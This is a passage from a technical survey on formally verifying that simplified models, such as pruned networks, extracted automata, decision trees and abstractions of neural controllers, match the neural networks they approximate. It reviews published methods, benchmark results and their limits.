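*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) turns such a puzzle into a question about top-1 equivalence by building two networks with two labels each. The first always chooses label 1. The second computes a number d that is negative only if the input meets every requirement. It gives label 1 the score d and label 2 the score −d, so it chooses label 2 exactly when d is negative. The networks therefore disagree on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The 2021 proof for ε-equivalence works similarly, with a second network whose output differs from the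 first's only on inputs that solve the puzzle.

Computer scientists therefore expect every exact method to take exponential time on some pairs of networks, though many real pairs are much easier.

### Tracking the difference from layer to layer

If a compressed network has nearly the same weights as the original, most of the calculation is common to both. *Differential verification*, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses this by bounding the difference at every layer instead of only at the end. Let x and y be the values in one layer of the two networks, and W₁ and W₂ the weights to the next layer. Then

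W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the second adds the difference that the new weights create. The method also adds any difference in biases. At a ReLU, the difference stays the same if both neurons are on and becomes zero if both are off. When a neuron could be on or off, the method may have to estimate the difference.

In the example with weights of 1 and 0.9, the inputs are identical, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never makes a difference larger, so the bound on the output difference is 0.1. This bound is exact, and the method finds it without splitting the domain. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a simpler case with two copies of the same network. Tracking the difference gives exactly zero, while analyzing the two copies separately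 accumulates error.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues built this into a tool called VeryDiff. They compared it with the same tool without difference tracking and with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. In most tests, the second network was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. The table shows how many equivalence claims each tool proved.

| Task | Claims tested | VeryDiff | Without tracking | α,β-CROWN |
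|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| Handwritten digits, top-1 | 1,199 | 885 | 895 | – |
| Particle jets, confident inputs only | 1,600 | 77 | 73 | 18 |

Many of the remaining claims were false, and VeryDiff found counterexamples to 153 of those for ACAS Xu. Where both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN succeeded, VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster on ACAS Xu. Its median speed-up on handwritten digits was 517 times, but this may be exaggerated because the settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time on a preliminary step. On handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62.

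Tracking the difference helps most when the networks have many inputs and similar weights. It raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352 for the digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs, but added only one proof for ACAS Xu, which has five. The benefit shrank when Teuber, Kern and colleagues moved from two hidden layers to four, and when pruning and retraining moved the weights further apart. Tracking would help little or not at all with an extracted network trained from scratch, with different layers and unrelated weights.

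### Leaving out inputs on which the predictor is unsure

Difference tracking did not help with top-1 equivalence. Suppose it shows that a label's lead over the runner-up is at most 0.1 smaller in the second network than in the first. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even for inputs where the first network's lead is zero. Under this bound, the second network's lead on those inputs could be as low as −0.1, which would change the decision. The same bound would prove equivalence if it were required only for inputs where the first network's lead is above 0.1.

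Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore require the same label only on inputs where the original network's confidence is at least some threshold c. Most classifiers calculate confidence with a formula called softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the confidence is at least c, the top score leads every other score by at least

ln(c/(1 − c))

For c = 0.9, the lead is at least 2.2, so the labels match on all these inputs if every score in the second network is within 1.09 of the original's. For c = 0.99, the lead is at least 4.6.

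With more than two labels, the check is slightly stricter than necessary. If there are five labels and the top score leads each of the others by exactly ln 9, the confidence is 9/13, or about 69%, but the check for c = 0.9 covers this input. A proof is still valid, but an apparent counterexample may come from an input outside the claim.

The particle-jet networks, designed for data from the Large Hadron Collider, have two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. Teuber, Kern and colleagues pruned 10–50% of the neurons and briefly retrained the networks. Of the 1,600 claims, 1,427 had real counterexamples, which is unsurprising because the accuracy of some pruned networks had fallen from about 75% to below 50%. In one of the harder cases, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove equivalence at c = 0.9 for a network with two layers of 20 neurons. Without tracking, the tool had covered only 19%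 of the input region after ten minutes.

For an extracted model, this kind of guarantee covers the predictor's confident mistakes, which a faithful explanation should reproduce. It does not cover borderline cases, such as a loan application that the predictor barely rejects, and these may be the decisions people most want explained. Raising c makes the claim easier to prove but leaves out more inputs, and at c = 0.9999999 the guarantee may cover almost nothing.

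### Newer tools and larger networks

VeryDiff's largest test networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) went up to five layers of 2,048 neurons, about 10,000 in total, by also allowing the weaker claim that the two outputs differ by at most ε on at least a stated share of the inputs in a region. SimCert replaces each neuron removed by pruning with one whose value is zero, so that the layers still line up.

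Li and colleagues used small regions, made by varying 30 randomly chosen pixels of an image and leaving the others fixed. After 1% pruning, with ε = 0.015, they could let each pixel change by up to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 and still guarantee the limit for every input. Requiring the limit to hold for only 99.99% of inputs raised the allowed change to 0.50. After 15% pruning, with a looser ε of 0.12, the allowed changes were 0.37 and 0.44.

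The share of inputs that SimCert guarantees will stay within the limit can be much lower than the true share. In Li and colleagues' example with one input variable, an older formula guarantees at least 13.9% and theirs guarantees at least 23.6%, but calculating the share directly from the same bounds gives 77.8%. Direct calculation is easy with one variable but gets harder with many.

*MUC-G4* (2025) takes the steps of a proof about the original network and tries them on the compressed one. This worked better for networks with rounded weights than for pruned ones, but the overall speed was still unsatisfactory. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that can run on encrypted data because its activation functions are polynomials.

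*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the splitting step. Its tool splits on whether the difference at a neuron is positive or negative, instead of whether a single neuron is on or off. The tool outperformed the alternatives on 817 problems. But these problems involve comparing one network's outputs on two similar inputs, so the gain may not carry over to comparing two different networks.

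Certificates for language models cover far larger networks but guarantee something different. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) covers SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and identifies 21,874 weights in its output layer, any combination of which can change sign without raising the average prediction error above a set limit. That limit on average error does not bound the largest difference on any single text, and the edited model is no easier to interpret than the original.

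### When the second model is a tree or a rule list

A decision tree has no layers of weights to line up with the predictor's, so differential verification doesn't apply. But if each test in the tree uses one input feature, each leaf gives the same answer over a box of inputs, such as all applicants aged 30 to 40 with incomes above 50,000. We can then compare the tree with the predictor one leaf at a time, by bounding the predictor's output over the leaf's box and subtracting the leaf's answer. Ordinary verification tools are enough for this, because only one network is involved and subtracting a constant loses no information. The power-grid tree with 100 leaves would need 100 such checks.

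In a rule list, each rule applies only where no earlier rule does. The region left for a rule may not be a box, but we can cut it into boxes. For example, if the first rule covers one corner of a rectangle, the rest is L-shaped and can be cut into two rectangles. A long list with overlapping rules may need many boxes.

The problem is still hard in the worst case, even when the tree has a single leaf and so always gives the same output. Checking whether a network stays within ε of that output is the single-network verification problem, which can encode 3-SAT.

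Trees with numerical outputs also have a minimum error that no verifier can reduce, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously while a tree's output jumps from one leaf to the next. If two neighbouring leaves predict 0.2 and 0.8, the network's output is almost the same just on either side of their boundary, so it must differ from one of the predictions by at least about 0.3. In general, ε cannot be smaller than half the largest jump between neighbouring leaves. A small ε therefore requires many leaves with small jumps between them, or a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant.

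Classifiers are hard to match exactly at the decision boundary. A tree might reject every applicant with an income below 30,000, while the network's cut-off shifts slightly with age. The two then disagree in a narrow strip, and top-1 equivalence fails even if hardly any applicants fall there. Restricting the claim to inputs on which the network is confident can remove the strip, because a network's confidence is usually low near its own boundary. The check then searches each leaf's box for an input to which the network assigns a different label with confidence of at least c. Any such counterexample also shows which leaf needs correcting or splitting.

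## Can an extracted automaton be shown equivalent to a sequence model?

A recurrent network can be treated as a transition system whose state is the hidden state, the list of numbers in the network's memory. Each input symbol causes one transition. In the simplest case, a final step labels every hidden state "accept" or "reject", and this label is the observation. The strings that the network accepts form its *language*. Because the network is deterministic, a finite automaton is bisimilar to it exactly when the two have the same language. Finding a promising automaton often takes seconds, but showing that it agrees with the network on every string, however long, is much harder.

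### The L* algorithm

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton for a language from the answers to two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether the language contains a given string. An *equivalence query* proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the answer must include a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly. The source of the answers is called the *teacher*.

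*Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes L* as constructing the classes of the Myhill–Nerode theorem step by step until they give the smallest correct automaton. L* keeps its answers in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. Two beginnings count as the same state as long as their rows are identical.

Take the language of all strings with an odd number of 1s:

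1. Start with the empty string as the only known state and the only continuation. It contains no 1s, so its entry is "no".
2. Ask about the strings 0 and 1. The answer for 0 is "no", so reading a 0 stays in the first state. The answer for 1 is "yes", which matches no known state, so 1 becomes a second state.
3. Ask about 10 and 11. The answers are "yes" and "no", so from the second state a 0 stays and a 1 goes back to the first state.
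4. Every move now leads to a known state. Propose this two-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

That took five membership queries and one equivalence query. The equivalence query matters more if the language contains the strings whose number of 1s is a multiple of three. The empty string and 0 get "yes", while 1, 10 and 11 get "no", so L* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings without 1s. Suppose the teacher replies with the counterexample 111. L* adds the continuation 1 as a new column, which separates 1 from 11, because 1 followed by 1 gets "no" but 11 followed by 1 gets "yes". The string 11 becomes a third state, and the next proposal is correct. L* works much like partition refinement, but it doesn't start with a list of the system's states.

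If the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the number of states. By contrast, finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a version of L* with a computer-checked proof. But even with that proof, L* returns a wrong automaton if the teacher wrongly confirms one.

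### When the teacher is a neural network

We can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string and reading off the label, but the network gives us no way to answer an equivalence query. As *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes, a finite number of membership answers generally cannot identify a whole language, and for idealised networks with unlimited precision no algorithm can decide equivalence in every case.

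Testing could prove equivalence if we knew a limit on how many states are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour. Suppose some automaton with at most n states matches the network exactly, and the extracted automaton has m states. If the network and the extracted automaton disagree on any string, they disagree on one of at most n + m − 2 symbols. This follows from partition refinement on the combined n + m states, which starts with two groups (accept and reject) and splits at least one group with each further symbol of lookahead until no more splits are possible. For the two-state parity automaton and n = 10, testing all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols would be enough. Usually, though, the only known limit on n is the number of possible memory settings, such as 2^3200 for a memory of 100 32-bit numbers, and the tests would have to include strings of about that length.

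The usual substitute, which *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes, is to test each proposal on random strings and settle for a probably approximately correct guarantee. Since L* makes a series of proposals, the allowed chance of failure p has to cover all of them. One way is to allow p/2 for the first proposal, p/4 for the next, and so on. To limit disagreement to a share q of strings, the i-th proposal must then match the network on

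m ≥ ln(2^i/p)/q

random strings. With q = 1% and p = 5%, this is 369 strings for the first proposal and 993 for the tenth. The cost is low, but random strings of letters and brackets, for example, hardly ever contain brackets that are nested several levels deep and correctly closed, so an automaton that handles only shallow nesting would probably pass.

### Dividing the memory into regions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples. They divide the space of possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. To find out where a region leads, they run the network one symbol further from the first hidden state that reached that region.

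Weiss and colleagues then explore this region automaton and L*'s proposal side by side, reading the same symbols in both. If the network accepts a string that the proposal rejects, or the reverse, that string is a counterexample and L* uses it to improve the proposal. A conflict also arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some continuation is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. Weiss and colleagues add this continuation to both strings and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts the proposal on either string, they have a counterexample. Otherwise, the region must contain hidden states that behave differently, so they split it.

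Suppose a network computes parity, L* has proposed the two-state parity automaton, and all hidden states are still in one region. The empty string and the string 1 both lead to this region, but to different states of the automaton. The network rejects the empty string and accepts 1, as the automaton predicts. The division into regions is therefore too coarse, and the method splits the region.

The split uses a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a curved boundary around one of the hidden states, and it adds only one region. Such a coarse division could lead the search to accept a tiny wrong automaton, so Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, cutting along ten dimensions to give up to 1,024 regions. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud instead divide the space with hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries.

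The extraction algorithm accepts a counterexample only if the network's output confirms it, so each state of the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. A badly placed boundary can slow the search or make it miss a disagreement, but it cannot add a false state.

### Small automata and hidden errors

Weiss and colleagues first tried the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark in which the largest automata have five states. They trained a network with two layers of 100 units on each language and recovered the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds. These languages may now be too easy to reveal differences between methods, because *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports a fidelity score of 100 on all seven without using queries.

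The next tests used randomly generated languages that need ten states and use three letters, and each extraction was limited to 30 seconds. The table gives results for GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, with three networks of each size. Agreement is the average share of random strings on which the automaton and its network gave the same label.

| Units per layer | States extracted | Agreement, 10 symbols | Agreement, 1,000 symbols |
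|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 99.9% |

Across 54 networks trained on random languages of various sizes, 36 extractions finished with an automaton that accepts exactly the language the network was trained on. An older method, which fixes a grid over the hidden states in advance, often produced more than 60,000 states on the ten-state languages and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

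The method was also good at finding errors in networks that had looked perfect. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found within seconds that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start. The test set probably missed such errors because its invalid strings were valid addresses with a few characters changed. But the extraction did not produce a usable model of this network. The last automaton it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

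Another network, with 400 numbers in memory, learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order with letters scattered among them. It too scored 100% in training and testing. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for this language, and anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned it. After another 85 seconds, the search found "aca11", which the network wrongly accepts. When time ran out at 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and more than 99.9% of random ones. This larger automaton describes more of the network's actual behavior than the correct one does, but it is much harder to read.

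Balanced brackets differ because no finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. Here each counterexample typically added one more level of nesting to the automaton L* built, up to a depth of eight, and the automata agreed with the two networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random sampling instead of the region search, L* reached depths of only two and three, and agreement was 87% and 94%. Near the end, the region search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, although that network had made no errors on its roughly 44,700 training strings.

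A user who cares about a single requirement may not need the whole automaton. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) writes the requirement as an automaton and checks each of L*'s proposals against it. If a proposal accepts a forbidden string, that string is a real error if the network also accepts it and a counterexample to the proposal otherwise. This method found misclassified inputs faster than random testing or checking a finished automaton. To show that the network meets the requirement, it is enough to show that some proposal that meets the requirement accepts every string the network accepts, as in a one-way simulation, but this is still a claim about infinitely many strings.

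### What a finished run establishes

A run finishes when the side-by-side exploration meets no conflict. Weiss and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee equivalence. In the final pass, they run the network forward from only one hidden state per region. With 1,024 regions and two symbols, the pass covers at most 2,049 hidden states. A bisimulation requires labels and moves to match at every hidden state the network can reach, so the run produces only a candidate for one.

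Proving the candidate correct would require showing where the network sends every hidden state in each region. Verification tools that bound a network's output over a set of inputs could in principle do this, one region and one symbol at a time. The proof would fail if the bounds for any region overlapped a region paired with the wrong state, even if the network could never reach the hidden states that caused the overlap. It is most likely to succeed when the network maps nearby hidden states closer together.

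In one experiment by Weiss and colleagues, a run finished with a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The automata extracted from the three networks in that group agreed with their networks on an average of 93% of ten-symbol strings. If the other two automata matched their networks perfectly, this one agreed with its network on only about 79%.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use *attention* at each position to take a weighted average of information from all earlier positions. Unlike recurrent networks, they have no hidden state that they update from one symbol to the next. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to extract simpler models from trained transformers as well as recurrent networks.

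In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) apply Weiss and colleagues' method to transformers, treating the list of numbers just before the output step as the transformer's state. They extract *Moore machines*, automata whose states can carry any label, not just "accept" or "reject".

This choice of state weakens the link to bisimulation. In a recurrent network, the hidden state and the next symbol determine the next hidden state. In a transformer, two texts can produce identical numbers before the output step and still produce different ones after the same next symbol, because attention also depends on the earlier symbols. Dividing these numbers into regions can still help find counterexamples, but even checking every point in every region would not prove the automaton equivalent to the transformer.

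Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers, three for each of seven languages, on strings of 32 symbols. The transformers had to predict the state of the correct automaton after every symbol. The table shows how well the extracted machines for five of the languages matched the transformers on strings of 100 symbols.

| Language | Correct machine extracted | Agreement on last ten positions | Average length before first disagreement |
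|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 3 of 3 | 100% | No disagreement |
| Moves on a row of three squares | 3 of 3 | 95.0% | 77 |
| Brackets nested up to two deep | 3 of 3 | 100% | 45 |
| Strings that start with 1 | 2 of 3 | 65.0% | 60 |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 of 3 | 49.6% | 18 |

Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method extracts the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language. The last row shows that it can also extract the correct machine when the transformer has not learned the language. Two of the parity runs finished within a quarter of a second and returned the correct two-state machine, but on long strings the machines agreed with the transformers no more often than chance. The search apparently found no conflict on the short strings it tried.

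The row for nested brackets shows how much a fidelity score depends on where one measures it. The two models agreed at the end of every string, even though they first disagreed after 45 symbols on average. By the end, most strings probably contained errors that no later symbols could fix, so both models only had to keep classifying them as invalid.

Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on valid strings only, then extracted machines from them. For the languages "only 1s" and "starts with 1", the machines matched the transformers perfectly, but the transformers' own accuracy was 0% and 42%. The machines lacked the "garbage" state that a correct automaton enters once a string can no longer become valid. Sequence accuracy, a widely used score, can miss this error because it ignores all predictions after the first invalid symbol, so a transformer can get a perfect score despite having learned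 the wrong language.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to copy both the labels and the final internal summary of a BERT-type transformer, then extracted an automaton from that network. They tested this on 16 languages, with datasets of about a thousand strings. For the 11 languages that the transformer could learn, the automaton agreed with it on 95–100% of strings. For four of the other five, agreement was 69–76%, and some of the automata had around 30 states, although the correct ones have fewer than ten.

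The fifth was parity, where the reported agreement of 99.6% is hard to explain. The recurrent copy agreed with the transformer on only 49.9% of strings, so an automaton that matched the transformer on 99.6% must have disagreed about half the time with the copy it was extracted from. Adriaensen and Maene also object that the automaton's states correspond to those of the copy and not to anything in the transformer, and they consider the copy unnecessary.

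### Models that write out their steps

A transformer gains something like a recurrent state if it writes down intermediate results. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-type models on tasks such as adding a series of numbers modulo 60. The model writes the running total after each input. That total is the state, so the correct automaton has 60 states. The next prediction was still almost always right when the researchers corrupted earlier totals, but accuracy fell to about 1.7% when they corrupted the latest one. This is the expected result if the model takes its current state from the last total it wrote.

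The researchers also looked for the 60 states inside the model. For any two prompts, they divided the number of neurons active in both by the number active in at least one. Ideally, this overlap is 1 if the prompts lead to the same state and 0 otherwise. They scored each pair by how close its overlap came to this ideal, and the average score was 0.991. They knew the correct automaton in advance, so they were testing for it rather than extracting one. The score does not measure what role these neurons play in the model's mechanism.

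After training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, the transformer got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100% throughout. The 60-state automaton is therefore a good model of this transformer up to about 21 inputs and a poor one beyond that, so any claim that the two are equivalent must include a maximum length.

### Towards language models

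Language models output probabilities, so they need a different kind of automaton. In a *weighted automaton*, every move has a number. Multiplying the numbers along each path that reads a string, then adding the products, gives the string's value. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network and then into a weighted automaton.

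In the second step, they run the network on every combination of a beginning and a continuation up to a chosen length θ and arrange the outputs in a table. They then approximate the table with a simpler one that a small automaton can generate. The error on any string of up to θ symbols is at most a constant times the error of this approximation. None of the L* experiments provide such a bound, but this method takes a great deal of computation. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 1.25 × 10^14 strings of up to three symbols, so even for θ = 3 the table would have about 10^28 entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet run the method on a real transformer, so its fidelity is unmeasured.

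The first step also has a gap. Attention weights depend on the last symbol of the text, and the proposed recurrent network uses that symbol from the start, before reading it. For a one-layer model that ignores word positions, running a separate copy of the calculation for each possible last symbol could fix this, but would require 50,000 copies.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns recorded runs of language-model agents into small "directly-follows" machines in milliseconds. Such a machine has a move from one kind of step to another if the second ever came directly after the first. The machines help predict an agent's next step and whether a run will fail, which is a different goal from equivalence. If one run goes "search, read, reply" and another goes "log in, read, delete", the machine also allows "search, read, delete", which neither run contained. Because the method uses only recorded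 runs, a missing move may mean that the agent never makes it or that nobody has recorded it yet.

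## What guarantees exist for models extracted from neural controllers and simulators?

For a network that predicts how a physical system evolves, verification tools can find transitions that appear in no recorded run by bounding where the network sends a whole region of states. The result is usually a simulation relation rather than a bisimulation, so the extracted model covers everything the network does but may also allow behavior the network never produces. Guarantees are harder to obtain for controllers trained in an unknown environment, because the environment's equations are unavailable. Those guarantees are statistical and apply to a simplified copy of the controller.

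### Dividing a simulator's states into boxes

Let a network Φ take the current state x of a system and an outside input u, and predict the next state, x′ = Φ(x, u). Applying it repeatedly imitates the system over time. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, turn such a network into a small transition system:

1. Run the network from random starting points and record the states it visits.
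2. Start with one box that contains all the states of interest. Take the box with the longest side, cut it in half, and keep the cut if it divides the recorded states evenly enough. Repeat until no cut is worth keeping.
3. For each box, use a verification tool to compute a set that contains every next state the network can produce from that box. Add a move to every box that this set overlaps.

The method was tested on networks with 20 hidden neurons that had learned people's handwriting movements. It produced 28 boxes for the network that learned an angle shape and 27 for the one that learned a P shape. If the network's error is at most ε, a move from one box to another also holds for the physical system when everything the network produces from the first box lands inside the second with a margin of ε on every side.

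In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024) replaced the single network with several small ones, each responsible for part of the state space. For one handwriting shape, they started with 37 parts and merged those that one small network could handle, which left 12. Their transition system for these networks has 11 boxes. Training took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 26.6 for a single network with 200 neurons, but the mean squared error was almost four times as large. Because the transition system describes the small networks, it does not explain the single large one.

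### Why a safety proof carries over and a failure may not

A network with one number as its state shows what the boxes preserve. Let Φ(x) = 0.7x for x between 0 and 3, and use three boxes:

| Box | Next states | Moves in the extracted model |
|---|---|---|
| High (2 to 3) | 1.4 to 2.1 | To high or middle |
| Middle (1 to 2) | 0.7 to 1.4 | To middle or low |
| Low (0 to 1) | 0 to 0.7 | To low |

The model includes every move the network can make, so it simulates the network. None of the model's moves leads upwards, which proves that the network never gets from the low box to the high one.

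But the model can also stay in the high box forever, which the network cannot do. Even from 3, the network goes to 2.1 and then leaves the box at 1.47. A bisimulation would require all points in a box to have matching moves, but 2 goes to the middle box while 3 stays in the high one for a step. Loose bounds can add moves that no point makes. If the verification tool can show only that the high box leads somewhere between 0.9 and 2.2, the model gains a move from high to low.

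In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) use a neural network as the simpler model and a set of known equations as the original. They train a small ReLU network to approximate the equations, use a solver to prove that the error never exceeds ε, and allow for a disturbance of up to ε in the network's output. They then prove the usual one-way result for such an *over-approximation*. If the simpler model is safe, so is the original, but a failure in the simpler model may not occur in the original.

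Their method also includes a step that could help explain a ReLU network. Such a network is linear for each on/off pattern of its neurons, so they rewrite it as a list of regions, each with a formula that matches the network exactly on that region. A network with 26 hidden neurons has about 67 million possible patterns, but only eight occurred in the states of interest for a jet-engine model. Across six test systems, networks with 10 to 28 hidden neurons gave between 6 and 32 regions.

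The one-way guarantee limits which results from the handwriting models also hold for the network. The first study by Yang and colleagues reports three true statements. One is that the next box from a given starting box is always number 25. Because this statement is about all runs, it also holds for the network. The other two are that some run exists, for example one that reaches box 12. They may not hold for the network, because the model might produce such a run by joining moves that no single state can make in sequence. In the follow-up, two statements that some run exists were true of the model and one statement about all runs was false. None of these three results is guaranteed to hold for the network.

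Yang and colleagues also delete a box's move to itself if no sampled run spends more than 100 steps there, from which they conclude that the network always leaves. In the three-box example, this would delete the move from high to high, although the network does move within high, from 3 to 2.1. Statements about the next time step could then be wrong, but statements about the next *different* box would still be right if the network always leaves eventually, which a sample of runs cannot prove.

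### Learning a bisimulation from counterexamples

The three-box model becomes exact if we ignore how long the network stays in each box. Every run that starts high passes through the middle and ends low. This grouping is a *stutter-insensitive bisimulation*, which ignores steps within the same class. It preserves the answer to "does every run eventually end low?" but not to "does every run end low within three steps?". Because the match works in both directions, a failure found in the small model is also a failure in the network.

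*Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) finds these groupings automatically for deterministic systems. Its program searches jointly for a decision tree that assigns each state to a class, a next class for each class, and a countdown for each class that gives every state a whole number. If d is the next class for c, the state after any state in c must either be in d or be in c with a smaller countdown. The countdown cannot fall below zero, so every run in c eventually reaches d. A class whose states never leave it is its own next class.

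The search alternates between two tasks:

1. Find a tree, next classes and countdowns that meet the conditions on a finite sample of states.
2. Ask a solver for any state, sampled or not, that violates them.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the sample and return to step 1. If no tree of the current size fits the sample, add a layer to the tree.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the grouping is correct for the whole system, even if it has infinitely many states.

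One example is a program that takes two whole numbers and keeps subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal. From 6 and 4 it goes to 2 and 4, then to 2 and 2, and stops. From 3 and 0 it subtracts zero forever. The search ends with three classes: equal numbers, unequal numbers that are both positive, and unequal numbers of which at least one is zero or negative. From the second class the program always reaches the first, and the sum of the two numbers serves as a countdown because it falls at each step. From the third the program never stops. These classes give the exact condition for the program to stop, whereas a standard tool would report only that it sometimes fails to.

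The benchmarks were ordinary software and reactive systems, which keep responding to their surroundings. On 24 versions of two clock-synchronisation protocols, with between 250 and 250 million states each, bisimulation learning took 1.6 seconds or less on average. The model checker nuXmv was as fast or faster on the smallest versions. On the largest correct version of one protocol, nuXmv's better method took 193 seconds to check one property and reached the 500-second time limit on another. Bisimulation learning also handled 12 programs that may or may not stop, typically in under a second.

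All of these systems had whole-number states and update rules that a solver could handle easily, and none was a neural network. A ReLU network's update rule can also be written as a logical formula, but each check would have to cover all its neurons. The related loop in *Neural Abstractions* took between 19 seconds and about five minutes for networks with at most 28 hidden neurons, and the solver's checks took most of that time.

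Some systems have states that can't be sorted into a finite number of equivalent groups. Suppose a machine counts down from any whole number to zero and shows only "odd", "even" or "zero". The display changes ten times in a run from 10 and twelve times in a run from 12, so no two starting numbers are equivalent, and the search would enlarge its tree forever.

### Bounding the gap between two recurrent networks

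A countdown proves progress because it always falls. A function that never rises can instead prove that two systems stay close. Donnarumma, Murano and Prevete (2015), in *Dynamic network functional comparison via approximate-bisimulation*, use one to compare continuous-time recurrent networks, which appear in robotics and in models of the brain. In the simplest case, the network is a single neuron whose activity y follows

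dy/dt = −y + w·σ(y) + I

Here σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, w is the weight of the neuron's connection to itself, and I is an outside input.

A *bisimulation function* V assigns a number to each pair of states, one from each network. It must be at least as large as the gap between their observations and never increase while the two networks run. Its starting value therefore bounds that gap from then on. To find V, Donnarumma and colleagues choose a form for V² with adjustable coefficients and require certain expressions to be sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Standard software can solve this problem for polynomials, so they first replace σ with a polynomial of degree eight.

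One comparison paired a neuron with w = −15 with others whose weights ranged from −16 to −20, all with I = 0. When both neurons started from the same value between −1 and 1, the tolerance rose from 0.20 to 0.92 as the weights moved apart. When the starting values could differ, it rose from 2.7 to 3.6.

The bounds became much looser with more neurons. In another test, the second network was a copy of the first with an extra constant input of 0.1. With random weights between 0 and 1, the average tolerance was 0.19 for two neurons and 13 for three. Activities in the original three-neuron networks can only lie between 0 and 3.1, so a tolerance of 13 gives no information.

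The proofs also apply only to the polynomial versions. The polynomial's average error is 0.063, and with a weight of −15, an error of that size changes dy/dt by about 0.95. The original networks stayed within the computed tolerances in simulations, but this does not prove that they would for every starting value.

### A small model of a controller's environment

A controller trained by reinforcement learning often works in an environment that people can run but cannot write down as equations. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn a small model of the environment and a simplified policy at the same time, from runs of the original policy. The small model is a Markov decision process with finitely many *latent states*, each a short string of bits. The training produces

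- a map φ from each real state to a latent state,
- probabilities and rewards for moves between latent states,
- a *distilled policy*, which chooses actions from the latent state alone, and
- if the original actions are continuous, a short list of latent actions and a way to turn each into a real one.

The distilled policy can run in the real environment, where φ first converts the real state to a latent one, and in the small model, where software can compute the probability of an event such as a crash.

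Two *local losses* measure how well the small model matches the environment one step at a time. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real and modelled rewards. The transition loss L_P is the average distance between the real and modelled probabilities of the next latent state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both averages are over the states the distilled policy visits in the real environment.

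Small losses guarantee that the long-run values are close. If Q is the expected total discounted reward in the environment and Q̄ is the corresponding figure in the small model, then

average of |Q − Q̄| ≤ (L_R + γ·K·L_P)/(1 − γ)

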